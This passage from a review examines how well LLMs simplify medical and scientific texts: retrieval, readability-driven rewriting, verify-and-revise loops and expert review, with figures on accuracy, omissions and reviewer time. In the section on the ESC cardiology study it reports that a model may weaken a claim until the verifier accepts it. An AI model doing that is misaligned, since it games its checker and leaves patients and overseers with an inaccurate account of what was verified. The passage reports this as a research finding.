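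An entailment model then estimated, for each sentence of a summary, the probability that it followed from the trial record. Without retrieval, the mean was 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.251 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, or about 0.19 overall. Retrieval raised the overall mean by 0.0125, to a little over 0.20. The share of sentences with a probability above one half rose by 1.3 percentage points, which would be about one more sentence in every eight summaries of ten sentences.

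Williams reports that this gain is statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001). A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if retrieval had no effect. It depends on the size of the gain and the number of pairs of summaries compared. If the change has a standard deviation of 0.1 across pairs, the uncertainty in the average change (its standard error) is 0.1/√*n* for *n* pairs.

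| Pairs of summaries | Standard error | Gain divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.0140 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 0.0071 | 1.8 |
| 1,800 | 0.0024 | 5.3 |

A ratio above about 2 counts as significant at the usual 5% level. The same gain of 0.0125 would look like noise with 51 pairs but would be highly significant with the 1,800 that Williams had. A significant gain is probably not zero, but it may still be too small for a patient to notice. The evidence may also be weaker than the *p*-value implies, because the 1,800 pairs come from only 200 trials and all nine summaries of a trial used the same ten abstracts.

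It is also unclear what the score measures. In the 51 summaries an annotator rated, the score had almost no correlation with unsupported claims (−0.058), the most common fault. Williams suggests that a plausible invention can score well because it doesn't contradict the record. But an entailment model should give such a claim a low score because it doesn't follow from the record, so this explanation implies that the model worked badly. The low average scores also suggest this, since the annotator rated factual accuracy at 2.29 out of 3. Nobody rated the summaries written with retrieval, so the study doesn't show whether they contained fewer unsupported claims.

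Retrieval would probably help most with explanations, which need outside facts, but the prompt did not allow the abstracts to be used for them. The database of drugs and diseases used in the search ended in December 2020, and a lookup for the cancer drug pembrolizumab found no abstracts.

A system can retrieve reliable sources and still lose accuracy when it rewrites them. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes MediClear, which answers questions about diabetes from health organizations' pages. A program scores each answer with readability formulas. If the text is too hard, the program prompts the model to shorten the sentences or replace particular words, up to three times. On 30 questions, the average reading grade fell from 7.1 to 4.3, and 29 answers met the sixth-grade target.

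Kafle and colleagues' system does not compare its answers with their sources after rewriting. Its prompt also contains a fixed list of about 30 replacements, one of which turns "glycated haemoglobin" into "blood sugar test". Glycated haemoglobin, or HbA1c, reflects average blood sugar over two to three months, but many patients would take "blood sugar test" to mean the finger-prick test they do at home. Krenn and colleagues give a better plain term, "long-term blood sugar". Kafle and colleagues judged accuracy only by asking ten people how much they trusted the answers, and a reader who didn't know the difference between the two tests would have had no reason to object.

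### Draft, check and revise

A program can also look for errors in a finished draft and have the model correct them. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) describes two systems that do this for news, Chain-of-Verification and RARR. Both follow the same steps:

1. A model writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that would check the draft's claims.
3. It answers them from its own knowledge, from the original article or from a search engine.
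4. It rewrites the draft to agree with the answers.

The source of the answers determines which errors the method can find. In the summary of the article on Zac Goldsmith, a search engine would confirm that the election was in 2016, but the article doesn't give the year. Like most question-answering measures, the method can't easily find omissions, because the questions come from the draft.

Arias Russi, Salazar Lara and Manrique (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework with Diagnostic Feedback for Iterative Plain Language Summary Generation*, applied a loop of this kind to 100 recent Cochrane abstracts. Separate prompts extract the key messages, methods, results and limitations, and another assembles them in the order Cochrane prescribes. An editor prompt revises the draft until an evaluator prompt approves it or ten rounds have passed. The evaluator receives 18 measurements of the writing, such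 as sentence length, each compared with 6,754 published summaries.

The table compares this loop with a single detailed prompt. AlignScore estimates how well the abstract supports the summary's sentences, and a higher score is better. The grades are Flesch-Kincaid levels.

| Model | AlignScore: one prompt / loop | Reading grade: one prompt / loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.782 / 0.799 | 8.3 / 9.4 |
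| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.770 / 0.795 | 9.8 / 10.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.740 / 0.800 | 10.2 / 10.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.754 / 0.782 | 12.0 / 12.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as evaluator | 0.754 / 0.764 | 12.0 / 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.850 / 0.840 | 9.6 / 12.9 |

For most models, the loop raised the support score slightly but made the text harder to read. Only Llama 3.3 with a different model as evaluator improved on both measures, so a second model may be a better checker than the one that wrote the draft. Arias Russi and colleagues call the results inconclusive, and they did not run significance tests or ask people to rate the accuracy of the summaries.

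AlignScore is also a poor measure of the quality of these summaries. The published human summaries scored 0.755, below most of the machine versions, presumably because their writers drew on the full review. Leaving out sentences that are hard to support can also raise a summary's score. Gemini's summaries shrank from an average of 661 words to 567 in the loop, and AlignScore doesn't measure what was lost.

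Another weakness of the design is that the evaluator checks facts against the extracted pieces, not the abstract. If the extraction step misreads a result, the evaluator will approve a draft that repeats the mistake.

The best account of how corrections go wrong comes from a related task, answering questions from the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a verifier checks each claim in an answer and sends rejected claims back for rewriting, in a loop. Between 85% and 95% of these loops ended with no rejected claims. The researchers point out that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the verifier may have missed an error or the model may have weakened a claim until the verifier accepted it.

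They audited 160 cases. Of the 59 that were real hallucinations, the correction loop fixed 38 (64%), narrowed 8 to a weaker claim, and did harm in 4. The other 9 had unresolved or mixed results. In 15 more cases, the verifier rejected a correct claim and the model rewrote it into an error. In another 11, the model watered down a medically defensible claim because it was absent from the guidelines. Despite these errors, the researchers estimate that the whole system cut the hallucinated content in final answers about tenfold. The 11 weakened claims show a risk for simplified text, where correct explanations are also often absent from the source and a strict verifier would remove them.

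A program can also leave the text alone and show readers which statements it could not verify, as *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* proposes for cancer research. Its LLM judges checked facts from plain language summaries against the source papers' titles and abstracts, and could verify 88.9% of the facts in LLM summaries but only 61.6% of those in human-written ones. Readers would therefore see more warnings on the human-written summaries, even for true facts taken from the full paper.

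### What expert review achieves

Krenn and colleagues conclude that health professionals must check every LLM-simplified patient text before patients see it. Their paper is a scoping review, which maps the research on a question without grading the quality of each study. Of the 31 studies they reviewed, 20 checked the content of the simplified texts, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 100%.

Eight studies of GPT-4 reported no factual errors, while one, on Spanish-language orthopaedic texts, judged only 52% of the content correct. The studies used different prompts, texts and scales, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence about another. Only one of the 31 studies rated omissions directly. A few others measured how much content survived, and in one of these GPT-3.5 kept 80% of it on average.

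Checking only for factual errors can miss texts that are hard to understand. In the four studies that measured both accuracy and clarity, GPT-4's texts were free of factual errors in all six analyses, but experts judged them understandable in only three.

These findings show that unchecked text is risky, but not how much checking helps. Krenn and colleagues excluded studies in which people edited the LLM's output, so evidence for their recommendation has to come from other studies. *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials* found that, for texts on jaw joint disorders, clinicians who corrected LLM drafts produced texts as accurate as those that clinicians wrote alone. The corrected texts also kept the drafts' short sentences and clear instructions.

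Editing can undo some of the simplification. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) had GPT-4o-mini simplify summaries of computer science papers. Readers from other scientific fields found the LLM version easier to understand than the original in 73 of 92 comparisons. Computer scientists then edited 47 of the texts, with instructions to keep necessary technical terms and the strength of each claim.

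One of these texts described a dictionary for computers with "38,000 English headwords", meaning entries. The LLM changed this to "38,000 main English words", which suggests only the most important words, and the editor restored "headwords". The LLM also changed "not suitable" for generating text to "not easy to use", and the editor restored the stronger claim. Across the 47 texts, editing raised the reading grade from 12.1 to 13.0. Readers compared only the originals and the LLM versions, so it is unclear whether they would still have preferred the edited versions to the originals.

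### Whether reviewers catch omissions

A reviewer can notice a false statement by reading the simplified text, but to notice an omission they have to remember or reread the source. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

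Other evidence is less clear. In the study of AI-drafted patient messages mentioned earlier, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, but missed at least two-thirds of both. The 30 clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* gave missing details and overconfident statements among their reasons for editing drafts. Clinicians therefore find some omissions, but they can't report the ones they never noticed. They had also been in the room with the patient, an advantage that an editor of simplified abstracts lacks.

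*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* shows which errors reviewers might overlook. An audit of 50 LLM drafts found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors each edited the draft with the invention, and all but the least experienced removed it. The same doctors had also written notes by hand for the six cases with omissions, and 21 of these 36 notes (58%) left out the same item as the LLM.

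The researchers take this as a sign that the missing items were unimportant. They may be right, but doctors can also share a habit of leaving out important details, as Cochrane summary writers seem to do with the limitations of trials. Either way, a reviewer is unlikely to restore a detail that they would have left out themselves.

Adding safeguards may help less than their separate success rates suggest, because they may catch the same errors. Suppose that a program finds 25% of omissions, close to the rate of the three-call fact-listing procedure on clinical notes, and that a reviewer finds 30%. If the two are independent, about 53% of omissions remain (0.75 × 0.70). If the reviewer finds everything the program found, 70% remain, and the program has added nothing. A list of required items, such as the condition, the comparator and the side effects, would tell the reviewer what to look for,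 but how much it would help is an open question.

### The cost in time

How much time LLM drafts save experts depends on the task. In the study of jaw disorders, clinicians took an average of 18.5 minutes to rewrite a text and 5.1 minutes to review an LLM draft, a saving of 72%. For plain language summaries of research, McMinn, Grant and colleagues (2025) timed ten medical writers on six abstracts in *Using artificial intelligence to expedite and enhance plain language summary abstract writing*. Their figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, are an average of more than 165 minutes when a writer starts from nothing and a saving of over 40% with an LLM draft, which still leaves roughly an hour and a half. Several of the researchers worked for Sorcero, the company behind the AI process, or the drug company UCB.

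In the randomized pilot trial *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, doctors either edited LLM drafts or wrote documents by hand. The edited drafts mostly received higher quality ratings, but the main analysis found no significant difference in the time taken. A secondary analysis suggested that drafts sped up discharge summaries but slowed referrals.

If a hospital simplified 200 reports a day, reviewing them at 5.1 minutes each would take 17 hours of clinicians' time. A faster review would leave less time to compare each text with its source, which is how reviewers find missing information.
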